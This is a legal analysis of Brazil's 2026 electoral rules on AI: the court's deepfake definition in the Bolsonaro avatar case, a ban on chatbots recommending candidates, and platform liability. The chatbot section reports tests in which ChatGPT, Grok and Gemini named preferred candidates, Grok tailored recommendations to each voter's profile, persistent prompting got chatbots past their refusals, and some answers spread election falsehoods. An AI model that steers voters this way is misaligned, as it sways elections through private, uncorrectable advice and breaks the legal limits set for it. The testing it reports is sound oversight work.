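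The disclosure made the video hard to judge under a rule against deepfakes. Most people who followed Brazilian politics knew that Bolsonaro was confined, and the video told those who did not. The message could work without anyone believing he was in the hall. Its value to the campaign was emotional, because supporters could see and hear a leader whom a court had ordered to keep quiet. A rule against synthetic imitations of real people for a candidate's benefit would clearly cover the video, while a rule against deception alone would give little reason to punish it.

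### The complaint and the defence

The complaint came from the Brazil of Hope Federation, a formal alliance of the Workers' Party (PT), the Communist Party of Brazil (PCdoB) and the Green Party (PV). The federation argued that the video was early campaigning, because candidates could not advertise to voters until 16 August, and that it broke the ban on using deepfakes to benefit a candidate. It asked the TSE to have the video taken down.

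Flávio Bolsonaro's lawyers answered that a message shown at a party convention is not early campaigning. His campaign also argued that a clearly labelled simulation is not a deepfake. The two defences were independent and would have had very different consequences. If the court had accepted the labelling argument, campaigns could have used labelled imitations of real people on television until the blackout. The convention argument protected this video and others like it, but did not help a campaign that wanted to use an avatar in September.

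Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court, who had overseen the coup case, warned that such technology could violate the terms of Bolsonaro's house arrest and contribute to electoral disinformation. Although the deepfake ban applies regardless of consent, Bolsonaro's consent matters a great deal to whether he violated those terms. If he had approved the script, the avatar looked like a way for him to address the public despite the order. If the party had acted without him, it is hard to see which condition he had broken. The election court was judging the party and its candidate, so its ruling could not settle whether Bolsonaro had complied with his sentence.

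The TSE's judges were divided through August. They postponed a 13 August meeting to align their positions because hearings ran long and some judges had commitments at the Supreme Federal Court. According to Fuzeira (2026), in *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes*, one group wanted a broad ban that covered even isolated edits to images and sound, because a ban without exceptions would give campaigns less to litigate. Others disagreed about penalties, and at least one judge thought fines were sufficient. Nunes Marques had suggested that AI campaign material could be acceptable when it did no harm. At that point, Fuzeira expected the court simply to reaffirm the existing prohibition.

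### The definition of 1 September

Instead, the court adopted a *tese* (thesis), a short statement of law that guides later cases. Under the thesis, a deepfake has to meet three conditions:

1. It is synthetic content that someone has produced or manipulated with AI or an equivalent technology.
2. It has a high degree of realism, enough to simulate a genuine recording.
3. It creates, reproduces or alters the image, voice or speech of a living, dead or fictional person.

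The second condition, realism, was the main change, because paragraph 1 does not require it. Stylised avatars, drawings and caricatures that do not resemble reality fall outside the definition, as Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha, mas não vê ilícito* (2026) reported. Most of the edits that need no label under article 9-B, including quality improvements and logos, also fall outside the definition.

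The thesis limits the ban on deepfakes to electoral propaganda, and paragraph 1 still requires an intention to harm or favour a candidacy. A realistic AI video of a senator in a television comedy could therefore meet the court's definition of a deepfake without breaking the rule.

The judges divided differently on the thesis and on the video itself:

| Judge | Accepted that the ban covers only electoral propaganda | Wanted to act against the video |
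|---|---|---|
| Kassio Nunes Marques | Yes | No |
| André Mendonça | Yes | No |
| Dias Toffoli | Yes | No |
| Antonio Carlos Ferreira | Yes | No |
| Estela Aranha | Yes | Yes |
| Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva | No | Yes |
| Floriano de Azevedo Marques | No | Yes |

The first column gives the five-to-two vote and the second the four-to-three vote. The Jamaica Gleaner reported that the five-to-two vote was on the definition of a deepfake, while Meio News and TVT News reported that it limited the ban to electoral propaganda. The thesis contained both points, and the two judges in the minority wanted a wider ban. TVT News reported that the four-to-three vote refused a fine, while Meio News reported that it refused the federation's request for urgent relief. Either way, the party and its candidate were not punished.

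Aranha was the only judge who joined the majority on one vote and dissented on the other. She agreed that the ban applies only to electoral propaganda, but thought the party had gone too far with this video.

### Why the majority let the video pass

Nunes Marques, the rapporteur, did not consider the video electoral propaganda. The audience at a convention consists of party members, and he said that political support addressed to them "is not necessarily to be confused with propaganda aimed at the electorate". Abrão (2026), in *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*, reported that Nunes Marques regarded the convention as a closed event even though the party broadcast it on YouTube. He also noted that the avatar never explicitly asked for votes.

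By four votes to three, the court adopted Nunes Marques's view of the broadcast as a general rule. Streaming a convention does not automatically turn a statement of support made there into early campaigning, and judges must consider the statement's content, language, audience and context. Nunes Marques said he could not infer from the use of AI alone that the party meant to get around electoral law or misuse the technology.

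The AI video of Jair Bolsonaro went unpunished because of where and when the party showed it. The majority did not hold that the avatar was too unrealistic to be a deepfake, or that its disclosure made it lawful. The video seems to meet all three conditions for a deepfake. It was synthetic, it reproduced the face and voice of a living man, and its makers wanted the likeness to be convincing. Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, nonetheless wrote that the court had settled on a definition and then concluded that the best-known deepfake of the election "did not qualify".

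The three dissenters argued mainly that, even if the video was lawful inside the convention, it stopped being lawful once the party showed it live on social media. They also thought the court should give weight to the AI manipulation whether or not anybody had asked for votes.

Villas Bôas Cueva and Azevedo Marques also objected to the thesis. Villas Bôas Cueva, who had written the Fortaleza decision, wanted to keep its approach. He held that synthetic content intended to harm or favour a candidacy is a deepfake regardless of how realistic it is. Azevedo Marques thought the resolution already banned deepfakes in broad terms.

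### Four examples

If the Liberal Party had put the same avatar in a television advertisement in September, it would have broken the ban. Campaign airtime exists to win votes, so the advertisement would clearly have been electoral propaganda. Neither the opening notice nor Bolsonaro's permission would have made it legal. The thesis applied most widely to broadcast campaigning, because broadcasters had to set aside 14 minutes a day for 30-second campaign advertisements, plus blocks of 12 and a half minutes for the presidential candidates. A clip of the convention that the candidate reposted on Instagram in September would be harder to judge. It would be identical to the clip the court let pass, but its audience and context would be different. A candidate who posts to the public during the campaign is normally addressing voters, so a judge would have good reason to treat the repost as advertising.

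An AI cartoon of a rival is not a deepfake if it looks like a cartoon, but it needs a label and must comply with the opening rule of article 9-C. In a decision of 14 August, the TSE said that criticism expresses a value judgment or a rhetorical association, while a factual accusation attributes specific conduct that someone could check and needs at least a minimal basis in reality. A cartoon of a governor asleep on a pile of money is criticism, while one that shows him taking a bribe from a named contractor on a given date is closer to an accusation. The definition of a deepfake covers a person's image *or* voice, so a crudely drawn governor who speaks in a perfect clone of the real governor's voice is probably a deepfake.

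AI can now give a campaign jingle, an old tradition in Brazil, the voice of any famous singer. Paragraph 1 covers audio on its own, so a party can break it without showing the singer's face. If listeners could take the song for something the singer had recorded, it is a deepfake, and it favours a candidacy. The singer's agreement would not change this, although the singer could lawfully record the same song in a studio. The court asks whether the content simulates a genuine recording, and a cloned singing voice simulates a studio recording. A party's argument that everyone understands jingles as entertainment would not address that test. An obviously robotic voice or a human impersonator would be safer.

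A labelled video of a dead politician is also unlawful if it is realistic. The resolution explicitly mentions dead people, which would have little effect if the ban applied only when voters thought the person was alive. The ban would therefore cover a realistic generated video of Getúlio Vargas, the president who died in 1954, endorsing a party's candidate. The party could argue that nobody would be confused, since nobody would believe Vargas had followed the 2026 race, but the ban would still apply. Voters could also mistake an artificial speech for archive footage, particularly if it were about oil or wages rather than a current candidate. A party can still use real film of Vargas, and removing the crackle from the soundtrack would count as improving its quality.

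### Can a label save a deepfake?

The resolution makes no exception for labelled deepfakes, and its structure suggests that the omission was deliberate. Article 9-B already bans unlabelled AI images and sounds, so article 9-C would add little if a label were enough to make a deepfake legal. The Fortaleza ruling supports this reading, because under it a campaign can break the ban without any proof that its video could mislead.

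The best argument for the opposite view comes from the new realism condition. Terra described it as realism capable of confusing the voter, and Meio News as realism sufficient to simulate a real recording. These descriptions can give different answers for an avatar that announces it is artificial. The announcement matters a great deal if the test is whether the voter is confused, but it is irrelevant if the test is whether the footage looks and sounds real, because a video of a convincing face remains convincing with a watermark in the corner.

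The test based on the footage is the better reading because it keeps the ban separate from the duty to label, and its result doesn't change when someone shares a clip without its opening notice. The majority's reasoning also supports it. The avatar had disclosed what it was, and Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign had argued that this settled the matter. The four judges in the majority could have rejected the complaint on that ground, but they relied on the nature of the event instead. A campaign lawyer in September would have been rash to treat the ruling as permission for labelled avatars.

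A fair objection to so strict a rule is that it bans some videos that deceive no one and may help some voters. For example, a labelled video in which a candidate's AI double explains a tax proposal in sign language is banned just as a forged confession is, even if the candidate approved it. The court seems to have accepted this drawback, perhaps to spare judges the same disputes over labels that the blackout avoids.

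### Objections to the ruling

The majority's reasoning is weakest on the broadcast. It treated the convention as closed, but while only members could vote, anyone with a phone could watch. The party chose to stream the video, and an endorsement from the most famous figure on the Brazilian right was bound to reach people who were not members.

The majority's worry was still reasonable. Parties must hold conventions before the campaign starts, and they normally stream them. If streaming made every enthusiastic speech count as advertising, parties would have to hold their conventions in private or censor their speakers, and voters would learn less about how parties choose candidates. But the dissenters could have objected only to the synthetic speech, since a human speaker at a convention raises no question about deepfakes.

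It is also debatable whether the lack of an explicit request for votes should have counted for so much. Asking people to receive someone "with open arms" as their candidate for president comes close to the phrases that the court treats as explicit requests. The separate test in paragraph 1 is whether the content is meant to harm or favour a candidacy, and it is hard to see any other purpose in this video.

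The decision to confine the ban to electoral propaganda has better support in the text. The opening rule of article 9-C refers to content "in electoral propaganda", and a paragraph in a Brazilian statute or resolution normally elaborates on the rule it sits under. However, article 3-C extends article 9-C, as far as it fits, to political content outside the campaign period. That extension still has some effect under the majority's position, since early campaigning is also propaganda and a deepfake that asks for votes in June would still be unlawful. The position is harder to reconcile with the Fortaleza case. Leitão had argued that paragraph 1 depends on the opening rule, and the court fined him without applying that rule's requirement of potential harm. In September the court confined the paragraph to electoral propaganda, in line with the opening rule, but there is no sign that it restored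 the condition about harm.

The new realism condition is also in tension with the May ruling. The two can be reconciled if the condition concerns how a video looks, which a judge can assess by watching it, and not whether it would actually mislead voters, which nobody has to prove. But Leitão's lawyers had argued that a deepfake must have the appearance of reality, and the court upheld his fine without asking whether his video did. A Workers' Party candidate therefore lost in May with an argument that the court adopted less than four months later, in a case that the Workers' Party and its allies brought against their main rival. The two results are not contradictory, since a TikTok post during a campaign is plainly advertising, but the sequence gave both parties a reason for resentment.

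Changing the test mid-campaign is also a problem because the Supreme Federal Court held in 2012, in a case about mayors who moved between towns to get around term limits, that a change in the TSE's case law during an election should take effect only at the next one. Terra reported that the September thesis applied immediately. Nunes Marques presented it as the court's first definition of the rule's limits rather than a change. The thesis was also more lenient than the May ruling, so campaigns that had followed the stricter approach did not risk punishment. Their only loss was the chance to use caricatures that less cautious rivals may have been publishing since August.

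The majority had the stronger case on realism. Under Villas Bôas Cueva's approach, an AI puppet show about the president would be as unlawful as a forged speech, and the legality of political satire would depend on the tools used to make it. The majority's test does leave borderline cases uncertain, because a high degree of realism has no measurable threshold, and a clip that looks clumsy on a judge's monitor may look genuine on a small phone screen. The group that wanted a broad ban in August had foreseen this kind of dispute. But AI tools now produce convincing faces and voices by default, so most cases will not be close, and the exemption mainly protects people who make their work look artificial on purpose.

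### What the ruling meant for pending cases

The ruling could affect more than 50 election cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). Some involved videos that simulated political support and opinion polls that never took place.

Under the thesis, a judge must now first decide whether a fake endorsement was campaigning. If it was published before 16 August and was not early campaigning, the deepfake ban does not apply, however realistic the video is. An endorsement published during the campaign usually passes this test easily, so the dispute is about realism. A convincing clone of a popular mayor is still unlawful, as it was under the Fortaleza ruling, but a campaign that posted an unconvincing one can now argue that it was not realistic enough to be a deepfake, a defence Leitão did not have.

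A chart of invented poll numbers contains no person's face or voice, so it cannot be a deepfake under either the old reading or the new one. The complainant has to rely on the opening rule of article 9-C and show that the figures are false and could affect the balance of the election. If a synthetic newsreader announces the same figures in a realistic video, the deepfake ban also applies, even if the newsreader is not a real person. The complainant can then win on that ground without proving anything about the poll.

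## What may a chatbot say about candidates?

Labels and the deepfake ban cover published material, but a chatbot can also influence a vote in private, when a voter asks it whom to choose. In March 2026 the TSE added paragraph 1-C to article 28 of the propaganda resolution to cover this. The paragraph prohibits companies that offer AI systems from letting them tell voters whom to choose, even when the user asks, and the user breaks no rule by asking.

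### The four prohibitions

As the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral worded paragraph 1-C, an AI service may not:

1. rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances of parties;
2. give opinions, state an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone in the election in any other way, directly or indirectly;
3. create or alter a photograph, video or other audiovisual record with a scene of sex, nudity or pornography involving a candidate;
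4. produce campaign advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

Item 2 is most sensibly read as covering what a service tells voters, not the work it does on a campaign's instructions. Read literally, it would also stop a chatbot from drafting a speech for a candidate, since a good speech favours whoever gives it. The court can hardly have meant that, because Article 9-B lets campaigns use AI if they label the result, and item 4 would be pointless if AI services could not produce campaign advertising at all.

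A company could also argue that article 28 regulates online campaign advertising, and that a private answer to one person is not advertising. But the resolution exempts private messages only when a natural person sends them, and a chatbot is not a natural person. The words "even if requested by the user" would also have little effect if the rule did not cover private conversations.

The paragraph has no start date, so it applied from March, five months before the deadline for registering candidates. Until that deadline, a company could argue that there were no candidates to rank, but this argument doesn't work for parties, which item 1 also protects.

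### Why the court wanted the rule

Nunes Marques mentioned his concern about algorithms in a single clause of his vote, but the civil-society groups that had asked for the rule gave a fuller argument. Boselli and colleagues worried mainly about wrong answers. Chatbots sometimes invent plausible falsehoods or repeat false material that another AI system wrote. Each user receives a personalised answer in private, so opponents and journalists don't see the error and can't correct it, as they could with a false television advertisement.

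Paragraph 1-C's ban on recommendations directly addresses influence over the vote, but not the separate problem of invented answers. Addressing those would require a duty of accuracy, which the paragraph doesn't contain. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for the runoff does not break the rule, because the error favours no candidate. The ban reduces errors only to the extent that it makes chatbots say less about candidates.

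The research group Aláfia Lab found in 2025 that 9.7 percent of Brazilians used AI chatbots as a source of information, as did 13.3 percent of those aged 25 to 34. Boselli and colleagues, who cited the survey, expected the share to grow as companies built chatbots into popular apps. The survey covers all kinds of information and predates the campaign, so it is only a rough guide to how many people asked about candidates in 2026. If the overall share held across an electorate of more than 150 million, about 15 million voters were already using chatbots for information, over three times Lula's winning margin. Most would not have changed their vote because of an answer, but the race was close enough for a small fraction to matter.

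### Three questions a voter might ask

If a user asks "Who should I vote for?", the service may not name anyone. It can explain what a president or senator does, point to the official list of candidates, or describe how to compare their programmes. A name is still an unlawful suggestion when the user gives personal details, for example by writing that she is a conservative who cares about crime and asking for the best match. A chatbot also may not decline to recommend anyone and then remark that one candidate "fits your priorities", because item 2 covers indirect favouring.

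If a user asks a chatbot to compare two candidates on taxes, the chatbot does not prioritise those candidates by covering them, because the user chose them. It can set out what each has proposed, with sources and in similar detail. It can probably also say that one proposes a top rate of 30 percent and the other 35, since this compares the rates without ranking the candidates. The answer becomes a ranking if the chatbot gives the plans marks out of ten or says whose is better. A statement that one plan would help small businesses more is harder to classify. An economist might defend it as a forecast, but it depends on contested assumptions, and to a shopkeeper it sounds like advice.

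Boselli and colleagues read item 1 more strictly, as a ban on ranking or prioritising *information about* candidates, though the text refers to the candidates themselves. On their reading, even a careful comparison would risk breaking the rule, because nobody can summarise a tax plan without deciding which parts to mention first.

**"Which candidates support this law?"** This is a question of fact, and for a sitting member of Congress the answer may be in a voting record. A service can answer safely by listing supporters, opponents and those whose position it could not establish. Listing only the supporters also answers the question, but it becomes a recommendation if the user has just said that the law will decide her vote. Hundreds of people can run for federal deputy in a single state, and a chatbot that names only the five best known has prioritised them, even if it got all five positions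 right.

The Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institute, studied the order in which AI systems name candidates, as reported by Caparroz (2026) in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*. The systems avoided telling people how to vote, but they named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7 percent of the answers that mentioned both.

Caparroz cautioned that listing Lula first is not a sign of political preference. He may come first because he was the incumbent, or because his party's number on the voting machine is 13 and the Liberal Party's is 22. But alphabetical order would have put Flávio first, so the pattern is not neutral in every sense. Item 1 bans prioritising candidates and does not require a political motive, so a strict judge could apply it to a list that always starts with the same person. Companies could easily avoid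 the dispute by randomising the order.

### How chatbots answered in tests

Within weeks of the court's vote, the news agency AFP asked chatbots who the "best candidates for the 2026 elections" would be, and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all offered names. Citizen Digital's *Chatbots at the ballot box* reported that ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" was that the "technically" best options were Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, and Romeu Zema of Minas Gerais. This plainly breached items 1 and 2, though one could argue that nobody was yet a candidate. Bahia Notícias' *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores* also reported that the main tools available in Brazil were still breaking the rule in tests before the campaign.

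Ekō, an international group that campaigns on corporate accountability, ran a more systematic test between 24 June and 1 July. It invented three Brazilian voters with different political leanings and put the same 25 questions to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI on behalf of each. According to Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026), the chatbots in most cases recommended a vote that matched the profile. Grok suggested Lula to the progressive and Flávio Bolsonaro to the conservative, adding that voting for Lula made no sense given the conservative's profile.

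The newspaper was more troubled by the errors. Meta AI wrongly stated that Jair Bolsonaro had been neither convicted nor imprisoned. It also stated that a congressional inquiry into organised crime had confirmed payments in a matter involving Flávio Bolsonaro and the banker Daniel Vorcaro, though the inquiry had closed months before their relationship became public. One error helped the Bolsonaro family and the other hurt it, which suggests unreliability more than bias. Correio Braziliense then ran its own test and found differences between platforms (Lopes, 2026, *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*).

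On 2 September, the anti-disinformation unit of Brazil's electoral court (TSE) told electoral prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when people asked them to recommend candidates. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) disputes this assessment as too generous, citing a new study of eight chatbots. The chatbots mostly got election facts right and at first refused to choose a candidate, but some prompts got them to choose one.

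*Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) describes a larger survey in which the tools also suggested candidates. The survey covered 1,679 conversations and 18,360 answers from Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Grok. Conversations averaged about 11 answers each, which is closer to how people use chatbots than a single question.

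The court's unit and its critics could both be right. A direct request for a recommendation is the easiest kind to train a chatbot to refuse. A voter who describes her views, asks for comparisons and keeps pressing over several messages gives the chatbot many more chances to recommend a candidate. The companies also changed their products between June and September, so Ekō's results cannot show how the same chatbots behaved during the campaign. The FGV study, published on the eve of the first round, is the best evidence that outright recommendations had become rare, at least in answer to the questions it used.

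The chatbots did worse on questions about the electoral system. Mori (2026) reports in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* that the research centre InternetLab mapped their answers to election questions and found that they reinforced distrust of the system. The Brazilian Report also wrote that chatbots cast doubt on the voting machines. A service could do this and still obey paragraph 1-C, because its ban on recommendations covers candidates, not the voting system.

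Most of these tests concentrated on the presidential race, but *Boca de IA*, a project of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), also covered the races for governor in five states. State races are a harder test of accuracy because much less has been written about the candidates. The project checked whether answers ranked candidates, how good their sources were and whether they included invented facts. It tested six systems in March and ran again in May with a seventh, DeepSeek, added.

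### What the companies said they changed

In July, the TSE (2026) ordered large online services to file plans by 16 August explaining how they would comply with the election rules. AI companies had to describe their safeguards against recommendations and sexual images, their defences against users' attempts to bypass those safeguards, and the tests they would run before and during the campaign. The order applied to companies with more than five million monthly users in Brazil, counting all of a corporate group's services. Google and Meta clearly met this threshold. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had to file only if it had that many Brazilian users or if the court asked it for a simplified plan.

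OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) describes several safeguards but no dedicated election filter. The company wrote that it trains ChatGPT not to promote political positions, that automated systems look for prohibited requests, and that staff can review cases and suspend accounts. ChatGPT should refuse to write messages urging a particular group of voters to support a candidate, but may summarise the electoral rules. Campaigns may use it to brainstorm slogans or edit a speech that a person will deliver, but not to run a public campaign chatbot or send personalised messages to voters.

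Much of this was not new or specific to Brazil. The behavioural guidelines that OpenAI cited date from December 2025, before the court adopted the rule. The clearest addition for Brazil was live vote counts from the Associated Press, which OpenAI also promised for the United States. OpenAI excluded some content from its safeguards, and it considers another company responsible if that company's app displays a ranking of candidates inside ChatGPT. A voter may not notice that the ranking comes from another company, and the resolution does not make clear which company has "offered" it.

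X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) was less reassuring about Grok. In August, five months after the ban took effect, it stated that SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, "is implementing" safeguards against recommendations. X Brasil expected all its election controls to be fully working by 4 October, the day of the first round. It promised only that the safeguards would reduce the risk of a recommendation, which is probably the honest promise to make. OpenAI similarly admitted that the same prompt can produce different answers and that no safeguard removes every risk.

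Google took a blunter approach in 2024, restricting worldwide the kinds of election questions its chatbot would answer. That reduces the risk of favouritism but also leaves voters without answers to ordinary factual questions. Gemini named candidates in AFP's test, which suggests that the restriction had loosened or did not cover that question.

Outsiders had little chance to check these claims. The TSE required companies to keep detailed stress-test results in the confidential part of their plans, and did not require them in the final reports due on 19 December. One reason for confidentiality is that a published list of successful tricks would help people repeat them. But three days after the filing deadline, Nascimento (2026) had argued in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* that Brazil had the ban but no public tests to show whether chatbots obeyed it. The court could have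 met both concerns by publishing each service's failure rate and withholding the prompts.

### Sexual images and attacks on women

Item 3 bans AI services from producing sexual images of candidates. People use such images to humiliate candidates and drive them out of politics, and most of the targets are women. Boselli and colleagues argued that removing an image later is not enough, because people have already seen it and the candidate has already been harmed. They cited a scandal in early 2026, when Grok produced about ten thousand images of undressed women and children. The ban makes the AI company responsible for refusing requests for such images.

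The item makes no exception for consent. In its narrower July order, the court asked companies about safeguards against *non-consensual* sexual content. If a candidate wanted an AI-generated nude portrait of himself for a satirical campaign, the resolution would ban it, but it would fall outside the order's concern. The difference hardly matters in practice, since a company cannot easily verify consent and is safer refusing everyone.

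OpenAI wrote that one system screens requests before they reach its image generator and another checks the picture before the user sees it. X Brasil said it had long used safeguards that "help to block" sexual images of real people, which would mean they were in place when Grok produced the images that caused the scandal.

Item 4 concerns the content of advertising. Brazil has had a law against political violence towards women since 2021. An advert that harshly attacks a female mayor's budget is still ordinary campaigning. One that tells voters she belongs at home with her children attacks her for being a woman in politics, and an AI service should refuse to write it. A human copywriter could still write it, but other parts of the resolution and the 2021 law would apply.

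### Local models, foreign companies and penalties

Paragraph 1-C applies to companies that offer AI systems, so it does not cover a voter who downloads a model, runs it entirely on her own computer and asks it whom to support. No company is involved in that conversation or able to block an answer. If she builds a public website around the model, she becomes the provider and the ban applies to her. It is less clear whether the ban applies to the company that released the model, because it offered the software but not the answer. Under the July order, platforms where people share open-source software did not have to file a plan but kept their other duties under electoral law.

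The resolution makes no exception for companies without an office in Brazil, but it is harder to enforce against them. Even a local office may not help much. X Brasil told the court that it has no technical or legal means of intervening in how Grok works, because separate foreign companies control the service, though it offered to act as a go-between. Brazilian courts' strongest measure is to block a service nationwide, which would be a drastic response to a chatbot recommending a candidate. The Supreme Federal Court blocked X this way in 2024 after the company refused to name a legal representative.

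Paragraph 1-C sets no penalty of its own. The statute behind article 28 provides for fines of 5,000 to 30,000 reais for the *user* responsible for unlawful content and any candidate who knowingly benefits. That wording is hard to apply to a chatbot's answer, because the company isn't a user and the voter only asked a question. The TSE also couldn't simply add a new fine, because its rule-making power is limited.

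The more practical remedy is a court order to correct the service, with a daily fine if the company disobeys. The July order confirmed that parties, coalitions and candidates could sue over breaches of the duties it set out, and one coalition filed a complaint with the TSE about Meta's AI tool. But a party first has to learn of a recommendation that a chatbot made to a stranger in private, and then show that the chatbot would make it again.

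### Does the rule keep useful information from voters?

In Brazil, newspapers, columnists, priests and neighbours may endorse candidates. In 2018 the Supreme Federal Court struck down a statutory ban on radio and television stations broadcasting opinions for or against candidates. It is fair to ask why a voter who can read such opinions in an editorial should be unable to get them from a chatbot at her own request.

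Defenders of the rule can answer that an editorial is public, so rivals can reply to it, and readers know which newspaper wrote it and can learn its leanings. A chatbot answers one person at a time and can adapt its answer to that person. A handful of companies also serve millions of voters, so a small bias in one product could affect more people than any columnist does. It is also unclear whose freedom of speech the ban restricts. When Grok recommended opposite candidates to two invented voters, for example, nobody at the company was expressing a view about the election.

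That example also weakens the case for a complete ban. If chatbots mostly match people to candidates they already lean towards, they are more likely to reinforce existing opinions than to swing an election. Matching is also useful because a voter knows roughly what Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro stand for, but may know nothing about the hundreds of people running for deputy. She could give a chatbot her criteria and ask who meets them, but the rule forbids a direct answer in the race where she needs the most help. A narrower rule could have allowed matches based on the user's criteria, provided the service showed its sources and considered every candidate.

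Chatbots were not accurate enough to match voters with candidates well. A matching service that invents a deputy's position on abortion is worse than none, and the voter has no easy way to notice the error. This is a good argument for caution in 2026, but it will weaken if chatbots' answers become more accurate.

Because the wording is vague, a company risks a complaint if it answers a question about candidates, but risks nothing under paragraph 1-C if it refuses. Companies therefore have a reason to refuse even questions they could lawfully answer, such as which senators voted for a bill. The court could have reduced that incentive by publishing examples of permitted comparisons.

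## What must online platforms do about AI-made campaign content?

The chatbot rule covers what an AI company's own product writes. Most AI campaign material reaches voters when a campaign or supporter makes it and posts it on someone else's platform. The propaganda resolution gives these platforms separate duties, mainly in articles 9-D and 9-E, which the 2024 amendment created and the March 2026 amendment extended.

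### Preventing, removing and reporting

Under article 9-D, a platform that allows political content must try to stop or reduce the spread of claims that are plainly false or badly out of context and could damage the election's integrity. It must write suitable terms of use, let users report posts, improve its recommendation system and publish the results. In an election year, it must also assess how its service could affect the vote. It may not sell boosting for such claims. If it finds such a claim or a user reports one, it must cut off access to the post and any income from it, and investigate the accounts behind it. When a platform has boosted a falsehood, the court can make it boost a correction to a similar audience free of charge.

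Article 9-D applies to AI content only when someone uses it to spread a falsehood of this kind. A forged recording of an election judge cancelling the runoff clearly qualifies. A cloned singer performing a party's jingle may be a deepfake, but it seems unlikely to threaten the integrity of the election. The article's reach is still wide. A coalition relied on it in a case against Facebook, *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), in which the TSE issued seventeen orders.

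Articles 9-B and 9-E deal with AI content more directly. The first requires platforms to remove unlabelled material and anything that breaks the blackout, and the second makes them liable if they don't. Until March, that liability covered only AI content without a proper label. Boselli and colleagues pointed out that the new wording covers any breach of the resolution's AI rules, including the deepfake ban.

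Once the electoral courts order a platform to take down content, the platform must also remove posts that reproduce it in whole or in part, without waiting for a new order. The rule covers "substantially equivalent" content as well as identical files, which stops people from evading an order by trimming a clip or changing its caption. A judge can also notify other platforms, so that a video banned on Instagram does not reappear on TikTok.

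The wording on copies is too broad in one respect, because a fact-checker who shows ten seconds of a forged video to debunk it reproduces part of the banned content. A sensible judge would consider the fact-checker's message, but an automated matching system compares images and sound, and would probably remove both the original and the fact-check.

Finally, platforms must give candidates, parties and their alliances a dedicated channel for reporting breaches of article 9-E. Voters have to use the general reporting tools that article 9-D requires. The dedicated channel creates a record of when the platform learned of a post, which could decide whether the platform is liable.

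### When liability begins

Article 9-E makes platforms jointly liable, under civil and administrative law, if they fail to remove certain content and accounts immediately during the election period. This means an injured party can pursue both the platform and the person who posted the material, and need not pursue that person first. The article covers AI content and copies, anti-democratic acts, falsehoods that damage the integrity of the election, threats of violence against electoral staff, hate speech and political violence against women.

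The word "immediately" is unclear because the article doesn't say which event it counts from. Suppose an unlabelled AI video of a candidate appears on Monday, the candidate reports it on Wednesday and a judge orders its removal on Friday. The platform could be liable from any of those three days, depending on how the court reads the article. Boselli and colleagues asked the TSE in March to clarify this.

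One good textual argument supports Friday. The item on copies expressly removes the need for a new court order, wording that would be unnecessary if no item required an order in the first place. But that wording may only mean that the first order also covers the copies. It would also be odd to create a special reporting channel for candidates if their reports had no legal effect until a judge agreed.

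Starting liability on Monday, when the video was published, is the strictest reading and the least practical. A platform cannot immediately remove a video it doesn't know about, so it would in effect have to inspect every post in advance. Starting liability on Wednesday is the most sensible reading. It fits the duty to remove unlabelled material without a court order, and article 9-D, which requires action once a platform detects a falsehood or a user reports it. If the platform's own systems had flagged the video on Tuesday, it would be liable from Tuesday.

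For copies, the resolution is clearer. The platform must act once it knows of the original decision.

A separate rule, Article 28 of the resolution, makes a platform liable for paid boosted content only if it disobeys a specific court order. This repeats a provision of the general statute on elections. In March the TSE added four exceptions: false or technically unproven claims that discredit the voting machines, incitement of crimes against the democratic state, posts that encourage people to overthrow the constitutional order, and political violence against women. The exceptions do not include unlabelled AI content or deepfakes.

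Read literally, the statute would make a platform that takes money to boost a deepfake of a candidate liable only after a court order, while one that carried the same deepfake for free could be liable earlier under article 9-E. Boselli and colleagues found no express rule on which article prevails when the two overlap. A court could avoid this odd result by holding that article 9-E covers the most serious content whether or not it is boosted, but the statute clearly protects boosted content, and the TSE may not rewrite a statute.

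### The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling

Under article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet statute, platforms were liable for a user's post only if they disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court held that the article was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Justices Nunes Marques and Mendonça were two of the three dissenters. Nunes Marques later wrote the March 2026 amendment, which extended platforms' liability during elections.

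Under the new general rule, a platform becomes liable if it ignores a notice from the person affected. The justices made some exceptions that are stricter on platforms and others that are more lenient. They left the electoral statutes and the TSE's resolutions in place as special rules.

| Content | Supreme Federal Court, 2025 | Electoral rules, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most unlawful posts | Liability after a private notice | For the categories in article 9-E, starting point unclear |
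| Insults and other offences against honour | Liability after a court order | No equivalent rule in article 9-E |
| Paid boosting | Liability without an order or notice, unless the platform acted diligently and in reasonable time | Liability after a court order, with four exceptions |
| Copies of content that a court has already condemned | Removal on a notice, without a new order | Removal once the platform knows of the decision, without a new order |
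| The gravest crimes | Liability for a systemic failure to prevent or remove them | Immediate removal, with no requirement of systemic failure |

The two regimes are similar on copies but differ most on boosting. The Supreme Federal Court reasoned that a platform approves each advertisement before showing it and can be presumed to know what it contains. That reasoning applies at least as well to campaign advertisements, since the platform has also sold the campaign a larger audience. Boselli and colleagues argued that the objection to article 19 applies equally to the electoral statute's rule on boosting. However, the 2025 ruling did not strike down that rule, so the legal basis for the TSE's four exceptions is uncertain.

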